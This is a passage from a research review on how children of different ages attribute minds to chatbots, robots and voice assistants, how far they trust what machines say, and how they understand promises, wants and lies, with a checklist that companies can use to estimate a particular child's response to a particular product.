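Dietz and colleagues conclude that children start from what they know about people when they try to make sense of a talking machine. A more modest reading is that the children thought of the speakers as two separate containers. Someone who writes one song in a red notebook and another in a blue notebook expects each to keep its own entry, without thinking that notebooks have beliefs. Either way, the children didn't know that the speakers shared information, and a six-year-old who tells a secret to the toy in the bedroom may assume that the speaker in the kitchen doesn't have it.

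Some older children understand that what they tell the one voice in their bedroom may reach more than one listener. In one of the Scottish interviews, a boy of about ten worried that a secret told to Alexa would travel through the whole "Alexa Amazon network" and come out of somebody else's speaker. He was wrong about the details, but he understood the general point.

### What makes a machine seem to have a mind

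In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that three things make people more likely to treat something non-human as if it were human. The first is elicited agent knowledge, meaning the knowledge that comes to mind. People know more about people than about anything else, and they fall back on that knowledge when they meet something unfamiliar. The second is effectance motivation, the wish to understand and predict what the thing will do. A child who thinks a silent smart speaker is sulking has a poor explanation, but it gives the child an idea of what to try next. The third is sociality motivation, the wish for company, which should make lonely people more likely to see a machine as a friend.

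The theory gives reasons to expect that young children will readily attribute a mind to the machine. A four-year-old has spent years learning about people and has no other good model of something that answers back. The machine's behaviour is also often baffling, so the child has a lot to explain. An older child who has learned how a chatbot produces text can use that explanation instead, at least when paying attention.

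In *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, Jayathilake and Ma (2026) used this theory to organise 35 studies, published between 2022 and August 2025, of under-18s and chatbots. They looked for chatbot features that seemed to encourage children to treat the chatbots as human. Nineteen studies described a human-like persona, with a name, a backstory, a human voice or frequent use of "I". Sixteen described supportive companionship, such as a chatbot that presents itself as "your AI friend", and 14 described help that adapted to the child. In ten studies the chatbot took a non-human form, including an emu, a penguin, a tree and a lagoon.

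These counts measure how often a feature appeared, which depends on what designers like to build, and not how strongly it affects a child. The fit with the theory is also loose in places. Jayathilake and Ma link adaptive help to the wish to understand and predict. But on Epley's account, people explain something in human terms when it is hard to predict, so children should need fewer such explanations for a tutor that behaves consistently and clearly.

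Speech seems to matter a good deal. Alexa, a plain cylinder, scored about as high for mind as a robot with a head and arms, while the vacuum cleaner scored much lower even though it could move around by itself. But these machines differ in many ways besides speech, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Researchers have better evidence on replies that fit what someone has just done, because they have varied this while keeping the machine the same. Flanagan and colleagues describe an experiment by Nadia Chernyak and Heather Gary in which 5- and 7-year-olds credited a robot dog with more feelings when it seemed to act by itself than when a person steered it by remote control. In another experiment, 18-month-olds were more likely to look where a robot was looking if they had first seen it respond to other people. A modern chatbot responds to nearly everything a child says, so it provides this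 cue almost constantly.

A robot's appearance seems to affect older children's judgments about its mind more than younger children's. In *A Robot Is Not Worth Another*, Manzi, Peretti and colleagues (2020) showed Italian children aged 5, 7 and 9 a picture of a person and a picture of one of two robots. Nao has legs, hands and a fairly detailed face, while Robovie has wheels, no hands and a less detailed head. The five-year-olds attributed many mental states to both robots, while the older children attributed more to Nao than to Robovie. Making a toy look mechanical might therefore make a nine-year-old less likely to think it has a mind, but have little effect on a five-year-old.

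Jayathilake and Ma go further, arguing that fluent conversation is enough on its own to make children think a chatbot has a mind, and that making it look less human may not help much. They base this on children also treating characters such as trees and lagoons as having minds. The argument is partly persuasive, but their evidence doesn't isolate the effect of conversation. Several of the non-human characters had faces or moving bodies, and others had personalities written to be charming. A proper test would compare children's responses to the same chatbot with and without the character, and none of the studies described here did that.

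Breakdowns can make a child more or less likely to think a machine has a mind. When a chatbot went silent or gave a useless answer, children in some of the reviewed studies said that it was tired, hungry, scared or dead. But a six-year-old in the American study decided that Alexa could not get upset, because when the child tried it, Alexa said only "I'm not sure about that". The flat error message apparently reminded this child of the machine's limits. An animated character that yawns when its connection drops would probably have the opposite effect.

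A child who knows that a chatbot is a program may still talk to it as if it had a mind. Children did this in eight of the 35 studies, and Jayathilake and Ma call it dual consciousness. A child might explain that people had programmed the chatbot and then ask whether it was happy or what its favourite colour was. A correct answer to "Is it a computer program?" is therefore poor evidence that a child will dismiss the chatbot's claim to be sad.

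### Does attribution fall with age?

The strongest evidence that children grow out of seeing minds in machines comes from research on robots. For *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* (2025), Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom ran three experiments with 415 children and one with 156 adults. In the first, children aged 4 to 13 heard about Drew, who was a boy, a humanoid robot or a toy bear, depending on the group. Someone had pushed Drew to the ground and called him a mean name. The children then rated Drew's mental abilities from 0 to 3, and the adults later did the same.

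| | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, rated by children | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 |
| Agency, rated by adults | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Experience, rated by children | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Experience, rated by adults | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

Adults credited the robot with quite a lot of agency but almost no capacity to feel. Children rated its agency about as high as the boy's and credited it with a good deal of capacity to feel. They also thought the push and the insult had hurt the robot nearly as much as the boy, while adults mostly didn't.

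In the next two experiments, with children aged 5 to 10, the gap between the boy and the robot widened with age for both agency and experience. It widened faster for experience, about one and a half times as fast as for agency in one experiment and more than two and a half times as fast in the other. Older children also found it more acceptable to mistreat the robot, and this was more closely linked to denying it experience than to denying it agency.

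In the last experiment, children could keep four tokens to spend on a prize or give some away. Older children gave fewer to the robot, relative to the boy, than younger ones did. A few children gave tokens to a rock, and the toy bear's experience score was also above zero, at 1.25, so some of the generosity towards robots may be pretence or politeness to the researcher. This complicates testing wording on young children.

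The two other studies with a wide age range also found a decline with age. In Flanagan and colleagues' interviews, ratings of mind fell by 0.16 points on the three-point scale for each year of age, and ratings of experience fell by about 0.2. Older children were also less likely to say that Alexa could have chosen not to make someone cry, and after age 9 children no longer said so more often than chance. Manzi and colleagues found that most of the drop in their combined score occurred between ages 5 and 7, with no reliable change between 7 and 9.

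| Study | Machine | Ages | Change with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flanagan and colleagues | Voice assistant, vacuum cleaner, humanoid robot | 4–11 | Mind and experience both fell |
| Reinecke and colleagues | Pictured humanoid robot | 5–10 | Experience fell faster than agency |
| Manzi and colleagues | Pictures of two humanoid robots | 5, 7 and 9 | Combined score fell, mainly from 5 to 7 |
| Andries and Robertson | Voice assistants at home | 8–11 | Mixed |
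| Kim and colleagues | Chatbot with a red panda character | 5–6 | No link, over a very narrow range |
| Langer and colleagues | "SmartBot" that writes and draws | 6–10 | No reliable link |

Among the Scottish children, belief that Alexa has feelings did not simply decline with age. The 8-year-olds and 11-year-olds were the most likely to say that it has none (40% of each), while 9- and 10-year-olds most often said "maybe". Younger children were, however, more inclined to think that it could be offended or feel left out. Possibly the 8-year-olds who said "no" answered quickly, while the 10-year-olds who said "maybe" had thought more about a question that adults also find hard.

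In the SmartBot study, attribution tended to fall with age, as is usual, but the correlation was only −0.19. With 37 children, that result is compatible with anything from a fairly strong decline (about −0.48) to a slight rise (about 0.14). Langer and colleagues suggest that children may keep attributing a mind to generative AI for longer because it has no physical presence. But the children in the robot studies saw only pictures or short videos, so those robots weren't physically present either. Nobody yet knows whether attribution to chatbots falls with age. The safest assumption is that it falls for feelings and perhaps much less for thinking.

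How children will see newer machines depends partly on why this decline happens. Older children also credit animals and spirits with less of a mind, so part of the decline may have nothing to do with technology. Another part may come from learning what machines can't do. Flanagan and colleagues found no effect of how many kinds of device a child had used, but they had no record of how often the child used them or for what. If older children became sceptical partly because the voice assistants of 2020 kept misunderstanding them, fluent chatbots have removed one of their best clues that a machine has no mind, and today's ten-year-olds may be less sceptical than these studies suggest.

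There are no comparable ratings from teenagers. If the robot results extended to teenagers and chatbots, a 15-year-old would think a chatbot can plan and reason but cannot feel. But Jayathilake and Ma include a study in which teenagers treated chatbots as romantic partners, and some tried to hurt or provoke the chatbot to see how it would react. Even a teenager who says a chatbot has no feelings may still act as if it does.

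### A checklist for one child and one product

Nobody has tested a formula for predicting how much mind a particular child will see in a particular product, but the studies support a rough guess, which a company can then check with children. The company should guess separately for agency and experience, because children often attribute more of one than the other to a machine.

| Age band | Thinking, knowing and choosing | Feeling | Where the guess comes from |
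|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | Most children will credit it | Many will credit it | Chatbot study at 5–6; robot and voice assistant studies from 4; nothing on chatbots under 5 |
| 6–8 | About half will | Perhaps a fifth will | SmartBot study at 6–10 |
| 9–12 | About a third will, and more will be unsure | About a quarter will, and more than a third will be unsure | Scottish study of voice assistants at 8–11 |
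| 13–17 | Unknown, probably many | Unknown, probably few | Adults' ratings of a robot |

The guesses for 6–8 and 9–12 come from different machines and different questions, so the small rise in feelings between them is no reason to expect older children to credit more. These questions then move the guess up or down:

1. Does it talk, and do its replies fit what the child has just said? If so, raise the guess for agency at every age. A toy that plays recorded phrases at random deserves a lower one.
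2. Does it have a face, limbs or an expressive voice? Raise both guesses, especially from about seven, when children begin to distinguish more between human-like and mechanical designs. A plain design is weak protection for a five-year-old.
3. Has the company given it a character, with a name, a home, favourite foods or a life story? Raise the guess for experience. This is the easiest feature to remove, although researchers have yet to measure what removing it achieves.
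4. What happens when it fails? A plain message that the connection has dropped leaves less room for a human explanation than a character that falls asleep or goes quiet.
5. How does the child think it works? Ask, and listen for people typing, someone inside, or a machine that grows up. A good explanation lowers the guess a little, but a child can give one and still worry about the machine's feelings.
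6. Will the child use it alone, and partly for company? Epley's theory predicts more attribution by lonely children. The evidence that a parent's presence helps is so far one small brain study.
7. Does the child know that other devices may share what this one hears? Below about nine, assume not.

If a five-year-old plays alone with a plush fox that has a name, remembers hers and answers her questions, nearly every factor makes her more likely to think it has a mind. The company should expect her to think that the fox knows things, wants things and can probably be sad. It is harder to predict what an 11-year-old who types homework questions into a plain chatbot will think. He will probably say that it is AI and isn't alive, and he may well say that it thinks. If asked whether it has feelings, he will most likely say "maybe", so the chatbot's own words could sway him either way.

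If chatbots are like robots in this respect, we should usually expect children to attribute wants to them more than feelings. Manzi and colleagues used the same questionnaire as the red panda study and kept the section on wants and intentions. The children in their study scored the robots about one point higher, out of five, on that section than on emotions.

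## Whether a child will believe what the machine says

A child can think that a machine has a mind and still doubt what it says. Psychologists have a standard experiment to test whom children believe, and in recent years they have run it with robots as well as people. It shows whether a child expects a speaker to be right. It reveals much less about whether the child expects the speaker to mean well, and trust in a promise or an offer of help depends on that.

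### The selective-trust experiment

In *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) showed American children aged 3 and 4 short films of two women disagreeing about the names of things.

1. A man puts a familiar object, such as a brush, between the two women and asks each what it is called. One says it's a brush and the other says it's a plate. They do this for four objects.
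2. The researcher asks the child which woman was not very good at answering.
3. The child sees a photograph of something unfamiliar, such as the plastic flapper from inside a toilet, and chooses which woman to ask about it.
4. One woman calls the object "a fep" and the other calls it "a riff". The child says which name is right.

Step 3 measures whom the child wants to ask, and step 4 measures whose answer the child accepts.

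In the founding study, *Trust in Testimony*, Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004) tested 3- and 4-year-olds with a reliable and an unreliable speaker. Children who could consistently identify either speaker went on to trust the reliable one about new objects. The others trusted both indiscriminately. In *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, Koenig and Harris (2005) found that 4-year-olds preferred a speaker who had been right to one who had been wrong, while 3-year-olds did not. Both ages preferred a speaker who knew the objects' names to one who didn't.

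Pasquini and colleagues made the two women easier to tell apart and varied how often each was right. The table shows the share of trials on which children accepted the name that the more accurate woman used for a new object. Guessing would give 50%.

| Familiar objects named correctly | 3-year-olds | 4-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 out of 4, against 0 out of 4 | 67% | 88% |
| 4 out of 4, against 1 out of 4 | 68% | 80% |
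| 3 out of 4, against 0 out of 4 | 50% | 80% |

The 3-year-olds favoured the better speaker only if she had made no mistakes. After a single error, they treated her no differently from a woman who had got everything wrong. The 4-year-olds seemed to keep a rough count. In a second experiment, they also believed a woman who had been right three times out of four over one who had been right once.

Young children also seem to assume that a speaker is accurate until something shows otherwise. *Early tracking of informant accuracy and inaccuracy* (Corriveau, Meints and Harris, 2009) found that 3-year-olds avoided an inaccurate speaker but did not prefer an accurate one to a neutral one. If this carries over to machines, a 3-year-old will fully trust a talking toy at first but could stop trusting it after it misnames a familiar object.

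Familiarity also matters. *Choosing your informant* (Corriveau and Harris, 2009) reports that by the age of 4, children trust a teacher they know but take into account how accurate she has recently been. Mistakes reduced that trust most among 5-year-olds. Children may likewise put more trust in a toy they have had for months, though none of these studies tested that.

Children do not need to understand false beliefs to tell which speaker is more reliable, because they can notice that someone keeps getting things wrong without knowing why. In the study by Pasquini and colleagues, 18 children answered every false-belief question wrongly and still did better than chance at choosing between the speakers.

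Chatbots rarely make mistakes as absurd as calling a brush a plate, however, and children find smaller differences in accuracy much harder to use. *Are children's judgments of another's accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?* combines four experiments, with 374 children aged 4 to 7, in which two speakers differed in how far wrong they were. The 4-year-olds performed at chance. In the combined results, 5-year-olds chose to ask the better speaker 59% of the time and 7-year-olds 80% of the time. When the speakers later disagreed, even the 7-year-olds accepted the better one's answer only 59% of the time.

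The method is also limited because it relies on what children already know. The children could spot the bad speaker because they knew what a brush was. A 6-year-old who asks a chatbot how far away the moon is can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so the child could keep trusting the chatbot after many wrong answers. The same is true of anything a chatbot says about its own feelings or plans, which the child can't check.

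### Robots as informants

In 2020 the psychologists Kimberly Brink and Henry Wellman tested whether 104 three-year-olds would trust an accurate machine over an inaccurate one. Some of the children learned new names from a pair of social robots, one of which had been accurate and the other inaccurate. They trusted the accurate robot more, especially if they thought the robots could think and decide for themselves. Other children, who learned from a pair of machines without faces or bodies, did not favour the accurate one. These three-year-olds seemed to consider a machine's past accuracy mainly when the machine looked like something with a mind.

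Xiaoqian Li and Quin Yow tested children aged 3 to 5 in Singapore. Each child saw only one informant, either a person or the humanoid robot Nao, who named familiar objects either correctly or incorrectly. Children of all ages trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate person. When the informant was inaccurate, younger children trusted the person more than the robot, while older children distrusted both equally. In Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*, Li suggests that children rely more on a speaker's reliability as they get older. Younger children may give more weight to whether the speaker is a person or a robot.

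Anna-Elisabeth Baumann and colleagues put the two cues in conflict in 2023, pairing a robot that named things correctly with a person who named them wrongly. The 5-year-olds preferred to learn from the robot, while the 3-year-olds showed no preference. The results were the same when the researchers replaced Nao with a small truck-shaped robot, so the robot did not need a human-like body for the 5-year-olds to prefer it.

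In a 2024 study, Rebecca Stower, Arvid Kappas and Kristin Sommer tested 111 children aged 3 to 6. According to PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, the study followed the usual steps with one robot and one person. When both had been right about the familiar objects, the children tended to side with the robot. Older children favoured the person more than younger children did, but only when the robot had made mistakes.

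Together these experiments suggest that by about 5, children judge a robot by its record much as they judge a person. The results for children between 3 and 5 are less consistent. The 3-year-olds in Brink and Wellman's study could use the robots' records to choose between two of them, but those in Baumann's study did not choose a competent robot over an incompetent person, perhaps because they also gave weight to being human. All of the robots followed a script about the names of objects, and none held a conversation.

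### Losing trust and getting it back

A child who uses a chatbot every day will eventually catch it in a mistake. *Shall I Trust You?* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2020) studied how children respond to a partner's mistakes, using a guessing game with 94 Italian children aged 3, 5, 7 and 9. A researcher hid a doll under one of two boxes. An adult or a Nao robot guessed first, then the child did. Each child played once with each partner, on different days.

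In the first phase the partner's guesses were always right, and the researchers counted the turns until the child copied three guesses in a row. Then the partner started guessing wrong, and they counted the turns until the child stopped copying. In the last phase the partner was right again. Each phase gave a score from 0 to 8, and a higher score meant the child was more ready to trust.

Children were slower to start trusting again than they had been at first, by 1.2 points on average. This was true with both partners, and overall the children trusted the robot as much as the adult. The 3-year-olds were the most trusting. Differences between the partners appeared once the researchers controlled for how well children understood false beliefs. The 3-year-olds then trusted the adult more, by about 1.0 point, and the 7-year-olds trusted the robot more, by about 1.3 points. The difference among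 3-year-olds is uncertain because its standard error was 0.67.

The children also answered questions about each partner's mind. They generally thought the robot had less of a mind, but they copied it just as readily. How much of a mind a child thinks a machine has is therefore a poor predictor of whether the child will follow its suggestions.

The game is less useful for judging whether children will believe chatbots because the partner couldn't see where the doll was either, so copying a lucky guesser made little sense. Children who understood false beliefs copied less, presumably because they realised that the partner didn't know. A chatbot usually has better information than the child, and a child who understands this has good reason to go back to it after a mistake.

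### Asking a device and believing it

Children often prefer to ask a device a question even when they are no more inclined to believe its answer. In *Children prefer to learn from smart devices* (Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues, 2021), 30 American children aged 5 and 6 could learn about obscure animals from an Amazon Echo or from a person. They chose to ask the Echo more often, but they did not trust its information more. With so few children, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in trust. The children may have preferred the Echo partly because asking it was fun.

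The preference grows as children start school. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026), the psychologists Lauren Girouard and Susan Gelman report that by the age of 7, children often prefer devices to teachers, other adults and friends for facts. The preference extends to science, current events and even predictions about the future, where a device has no special advantage.

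Young children mostly ask voice assistants about the outside world. *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* describes a study in which 18 families with children aged 5 and 6 received smart speakers. About a quarter of the children's questions concerned science and technology, and 9% concerned personal information. A child who uses a speaker this way gains a lot of experience with its answers about dinosaurs and the weather, but hardly any with what it does when the child is upset.

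### ChatGPT or a parent

Most of the studies so far compared a machine with a stranger. Kim Astor and Gustaf Gredebäck of Uppsala University, with the independent researchers Katja Kallin and Adam Ström, compared a machine with the child's mother or father. They published the results in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* in September 2026, and SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes the study in detail.

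The team tested 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds in Sweden in 2025. Each child first chatted for about five minutes on an iPad with ChatGPT's voice mode, which already had the child's name and interests, and then saw a short demonstration of what it could do. The parent waited in a nearby room and could answer by smartphone. The researchers then gave the child 21 questions, and for each one the child chose whether ChatGPT or the parent should answer. Only the chosen source replied. The microphones were off between turns, so parents never knew when the child had chosen ChatGPT instead.

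There were seven questions of each kind. Factual questions included how far away the moon is. Personal questions were about the child's own life, such as their first word. Social questions were about other people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but says nothing. The scores run from −7, for always choosing the parent, to +7, for always choosing the AI. The figures in brackets convert each average score into the number of questions, out of seven, for which children chose the AI.

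| Kind of question | Six-year-olds | Eight-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | +2.23 (4.6) | +2.09 (4.5) |
| Social | +2.74 (4.9) | +2.83 (4.9) |
| Personal | −2.60 (2.2) | −4.26 (1.4) |

The researchers had predicted the results for factual and personal questions but made no prediction about social ones. The children turned to the AI slightly more often for social questions than for factual ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

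The AI had an unfair advantage because the children had just spent time getting to know it, and it was probably the more exciting choice. Novelty alone can't explain the pattern, though, because the same children firmly preferred their parents for questions about their own lives. The difference between kinds of question is therefore better evidence than the children's overall enthusiasm for the AI. All the children came from one university city, and the researchers tested the two age groups at different times, which weakens any comparison between the groups.

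When asked who knew the most about things, 51% of the children said the AI, 23% said their parent and 26% said both knew the same. Only one of the 35 eight-year-olds chose the parent. Yet 82% of all the children, and 94% of the eight-year-olds, said the AI could make mistakes, which implies that roughly 70% of the six-year-olds said so. Astor and colleagues call this a "developmental paradox" because the older children were more aware that the AI could be wrong but also rated its knowledge higher relative to their parents'.

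Someone can know that an encyclopaedia contains errors and still think it a better source than their father, so the finding is less paradoxical than it sounds. It does matter for the statement "AI like me can make mistakes that hurt people", because most eight-year-olds will already know that AI can make mistakes. Telling them so probably won't make them much less likely to consult it.

One six-year-old explained that "Everyone can make mistakes." Another, asked the same question about the AI, answered "Yes, he just lied." The second child interpreted an error as a deliberate act, and so judged the machine's honesty rather than its knowledge. This is only one remark, and children learn to tell lies from mistakes over several years. But it shows that a company can't assume a child will see a wrong answer as a technical fault.

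The study also measured only whom the children wanted to ask. They never heard the two sources give conflicting answers, so we don't know whose word they would have accepted in a disagreement. The researchers didn't ask the children to explain their choices, but one child said, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me." Even this reason for preferring a parent is about what the parent knows, and the child didn't mention the parent caring more.

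### Being right and meaning well

When a machine tells a child "I promise I'll never hurt you," the child can't look up whether that is true. Believing it requires trust in the machine's goodwill, but nearly all the experiments described so far measured trust in knowledge.

A chatbot's correct answers are weak evidence that it was designed with the child's welfare in mind, although a hundred of them can make it feel dependable in general. Evidence supports one explanation over another only if it would be more likely under the first. One toy might be designed for the child's welfare, and another to keep the child talking until the parents pay for a subscription. Both will say that spiders have eight legs, because people wouldn't buy a toy that got such facts wrong. A hundred correct answers of this kind are about equally likely from either toy, so they do almost nothing to show which one the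 child has.

A person's accuracy can sometimes reveal goodwill. A shopkeeper who admits that the cheaper bicycle is better gives up some profit to tell the truth, which is a reason to trust him. Naming a brush correctly requires no such sacrifice. More telling evidence of a companion chatbot's goodwill would be how it responds when the child's interests conflict with the company's, for example when a child says it's bedtime. Children rarely know about the conflict, so they miss this evidence even when it's there.

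A chatbot can also answer questions about volcanoes accurately while its claim to care about the child comes from a line in a character description. A mistake about volcanoes doesn't show that it means harm, either.

#### What the few relevant studies found

After the naming task, Stower, Kappas and Sommer asked the children whom they would rather tell a secret to, have as a friend and have as a teacher. These questions come close to measuring goodwill. The children tended to choose the robot, and their answers seemed largely unrelated to whether it had got names right. They were also more likely to say that the unreliable person had done things on purpose than that the unreliable robot had. They seem to have excused the robot's errors as accidents, unlike the Swedish six-year-old who thought that ChatGPT had lied.

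Wanting to tell a robot a secret is not quite the same as trusting it. A child might choose the robot because it is new and fun, or because it doesn't look like someone who would tell a teacher. Even so, the result suggests that a toy's mistakes may not teach children to keep their distance, since they may go on confiding in it after they stop believing what it says about toilet parts.

An earlier meta-analysis by Stower and three other researchers, published in 2021, pooled the results of 20 studies of children and robots. It treated trust in a robot's competence separately from social trust, which is closer to trust in goodwill. It found tentative evidence that children had less trust in the competence of more human-like robots. For social trust, the direction of the results seemed to depend on whether researchers asked children for their opinions or observed what they did. Both are reasonable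 ways to measure social trust, so it may not be possible to give one number for how far children trust robots. Many of the studies were also too small to be reliable.

The clearest evidence that children can confuse accuracy with goodwill comes from a study using human strangers. In *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children* (Mou, Mu and colleagues, 2025), 120 Chinese children aged 3 to 6 each met an unfamiliar adult in a classroom at their kindergarten. The stranger claimed to know the child's parents, named them either correctly or incorrectly, and then invited the child to come out to a car to fetch a present.

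Among the 5- and 6-year-olds, 11 of the 30 who had heard the right names agreed to go, compared with 2 of the 30 who had heard the wrong ones. Most of that difference came from the experiment with a female stranger, in which 7 of 15 agreed after hearing the right names and 1 of 15 after hearing the wrong ones. With a male stranger, 4 of 15 and 1 of 15 agreed, too small a difference to rely on. Among the 3- and 4-year-olds, more than half agreed to go whether the names were right or wrong.

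The older children checked what the stranger said against what they knew, which is the skill children need to do well in selective-trust experiments. Most of those who caught an error refused. The others put themselves in real danger because the stranger got two names right. Their inference was understandable, since people who know your parents' names are usually friends of the family, but anyone can find out a name.

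A talking toy is in a similar position to that stranger. It may use a child's name and mention their favourite food and dog because a parent typed these details into an app or the child supplied them last week. To a 5-year-old, this could look like a family member's knowledge. These personal details may well do more than correct facts about spiders to make the child trust the toy's goodwill. That would also explain why reliability mattered so much in the kindergarten and so little to the children choosing a robot friend, but this explanation is a guess that nobody has tested with a machine.

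Teaching seems to offer some protection. All 34 children who refused to go with the man had learned that they should not leave with strangers, compared with only 6 of the 23 who agreed to go and whose knowledge the researchers could classify. Mou and colleagues did not randomly assign children to this teaching, so other differences between the children may explain part of the gap. Few children will have heard a similar rule about a toy that says it loves them, whereas many have heard the rule about strangers since they were 3.

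Children can also mistake kindness for knowledge. In 2013 the psychologists Asheley Landrum, Candice Mills and Angie Johnston told preschoolers about a mean expert and a nice person with no expertise. The children tended to accept the nice person's claims, and credited that person with knowledge, even on the expert's subject. If children treat machines similarly, a chatbot that says "I want to help you" in a warm voice may seem more credible in everything else it says.

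#### The people behind the machine

How far a machine's promise can be trusted depends largely on the company that runs it, and younger children don't seem to think much about the people behind it. Girouard and Gelman explained location trackers to participants ranging from 4-year-olds to adults and asked whether it was acceptable to track someone else's belongings. Adults consistently disapproved, often mentioning theft, stalking or privacy. Children under about 11 thought almost entirely about how useful the tracker would be for finding lost things. They were also untroubled by a stranger looking at photos that someone had stored online, and often held the owner responsible for putting them there.

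The Joan Ganz Cooney Center article is about trackers and photos, so it can't show what a 9-year-old thinks about the company behind a chatbot. But it suggests that many children under 11 won't ask on their own who benefits when a toy says "I'd be sad if you left."

There is less evidence on teenagers. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a project in which middle and high school students built their own chatbots and judged how far to trust them. Some students based their trust on whether the chatbot served its purpose rather than whether its answers were correct. The middle school students trusted their chatbots more than the quality of the designs justified, while the high school students' trust was more conditional. The two groups had different lessons and settings, so age may not explain the difference. People also tend to think well of things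 they have made, which may have raised the students' trust.

None of these studies asked children to decide whether to believe a machine's promise. Until one does, it is prudent to assume that children up to about 8 will believe "I promise I'll never hurt you" from a friendly machine that calls them by name, even if it has been wrong about other things. The evidence on 9- to 12-year-olds is thinner, but the tracker study gives little reason to expect them to suspect the company's motives. Teenagers may doubt a company and still trust a chatbot they have confided in every night for a month.

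Believing the statement "I'm a computer program and I don't have feelings" requires a different kind of trust. A child can accept it because the machine seems to know everything, without deciding whether the machine is kind. The better a product is at homework, the more readily an eight-year-old will probably accept what it says about itself, including claims that its skill at homework doesn't support.

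## How statements about wants, promises and harm are understood at different ages

A child can believe what a chatbot says and still misunderstand it. For example, a five-year-old may understand "I promise I'll never hurt you" differently from the adult who approved the wording. Most of what psychologists know about how children of different ages understand such sentences comes from studies in which the speaker is human, usually a character in a short story. There is less evidence about statements made by machines, and much of it concerns robots.

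### Wanting and intending

Four-year-olds tend to think that people have to act on their desires, so they may hear "I want to help you" as a guarantee. They may also hear it as proof of good character. *Do Children Ascribe the Ability to Choose to Humanoid Robots?* (Flanagan, Rottman and Howard) describes a study in which 3- to 5-year-olds thought it better to tidy up toys because one wants to than to do it while wishing to play outside. Older children and adults gave more credit to someone who tidied up but would rather have been playing.

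Young children see moral rules much as they see desires. According to Flanagan and Kushnir, four-year-olds believe that people have to follow moral and social rules. Older children see following a rule as a choice that a person is responsible for. An older child can therefore hear "I want to help you" and still wonder whether the speaker will choose to help.

Some young children find it hard to accept that anyone wants to do harm. *The development of intent-based moral judgment* (Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues, 2013) describes a preliminary check in which 20 four-year-olds heard a story about a boy who wanted to break a mirror and broke it by throwing a ball at it. Eight times, a child denied that the boy had wanted to break it, although they had been told he did. None of the 16 five-year-olds who heard the same story made this mistake.

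### Promises

Young children, unlike adults, often don't distinguish between making a promise and keeping it. The psychologist Janet Astington showed this in several experiments in the 1980s, which *Young children's understanding that promising guarantees performance* (Lyon and Evans, 2013) reviews.

In one experiment, children aged 5 to 11 heard either "the girl is promising to feed the dog" or "the girl is feeding the dog". They then chose between a picture of the girl talking to an adult and a picture of her feeding the dog. The 5-year-olds, and to some extent the 7-year-olds, failed to tell the two sentences apart.

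In one study, children aged 5 to 13 heard six stories in which a character said "I promise" about something they would do themselves or something they could only predict, such as that it wouldn't rain. From about 7, most children distinguished the two when judging whether the speaker was naughty if it didn't happen. The 13-year-olds were the only group in which most children said the prediction wasn't a promise. Before 13, children didn't understand that a broken promise is still a promise. Younger children seemed to reason that if the thing never happened, nobody had promised it.

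*Young children's understanding of promising* (1998) varied the procedure with 32 children, mostly between five and a half and six, to test whether the stories had been too hard. The changes made no difference, and the children still based their answers on whether the promised event had happened.

Psychologists disagree about how young children understand promises. In a 1988 study, Josef Perner and a co-author found that children under 9 missed the difference between agreeing with someone to do a thing and merely saying that one will do it, which matters because in the first case the other person is relying on it. Perner later concluded that children under 9 or 10 don't grasp the full moral force of an oath. Lyon and Evans point out that these children judged both speakers equally naughty. On their reading, young children take promises more seriously than adults do, and take ordinary statements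 about the future nearly as seriously.

Some evidence fits this reading less well. When 5-year-olds explained why they trusted one child in a story over another, they almost never mentioned whether that child had kept a promise. They based their choice on who had done nice things. Astington (1988) also had children aged 4 to 11 speak for a doll talking to another doll. Most children at every age committed the doll to doing something, but only the older ones used the word "promise" to reassure the listener. The task may have been a little confusing, because most of the children who said "I promise" needed several prompts first.

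Lyon and Evans devised an easier test for 102 American children aged 3 to 6. A red girl and a blue girl each said something about putting a toy in her box, such as "I promise I'll put a toy in my box" and "I might put a toy in my box". The child then guessed which box held a toy.

- Children of all ages understood that "will" is stronger than "might".
- From 4, they understood that "promise" is stronger than "might".
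- Only the 6-year-olds reliably chose "promise" over "will". The 3-year-olds reliably chose "will".

A 3-year-old is likely to find "I'll never hurt you" at least as convincing as "I promise I'll never hurt you." The word "promise" makes the statement more convincing only from about the age when children start school.

The researchers repeated the test with 96 children aged 4 to 7 who had been removed from their parents because of maltreatment. These children showed the same pattern but reached each step later, apparently because they had smaller vocabularies. Adults have already hurt some of them, so "I promise I'll never hurt you" probably matters more to them than to most children.

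These experiments didn't cover promises never to do something. A child can tell by bedtime whether someone kept a promise to feed the dog, but there is no point at which a promise never to hurt someone has finally been kept. If a 5-year-old judges promises by what happens, each day without harm will seem to confirm the toy's promise.

### Lies, mistakes and jokes

Shortly before they turn four, children begin to understand that "truth" refers to true statements and "lie" to false ones, and that telling the truth is good. They can recognise a lie long before they can define one. However, they tend to call any statement about wrongdoing a lie, even when it is true. Lyon and Evans warn lawyers who question child witnesses about this tendency, but it applies equally to a chatbot's statement that "AI like me can make mistakes that hurt people". A 4-year-old who calls that sentence a lie may only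 mean that it is about something horrible.

Children take longer to separate lies from honest mistakes. In 1932 the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget reported that children of about six or seven often called any false statement a lie, even if the speaker believed it. In 1984 Heinz Wimmer, Silvia Gruber and Josef Perner found that part of the problem was vocabulary. Many young children said a misinformed speaker had "lied" but didn't think the speaker deserved blame. When a six-year-old in the Uppsala study said that the AI "just lied", the child may have meant only that it had got something wrong.

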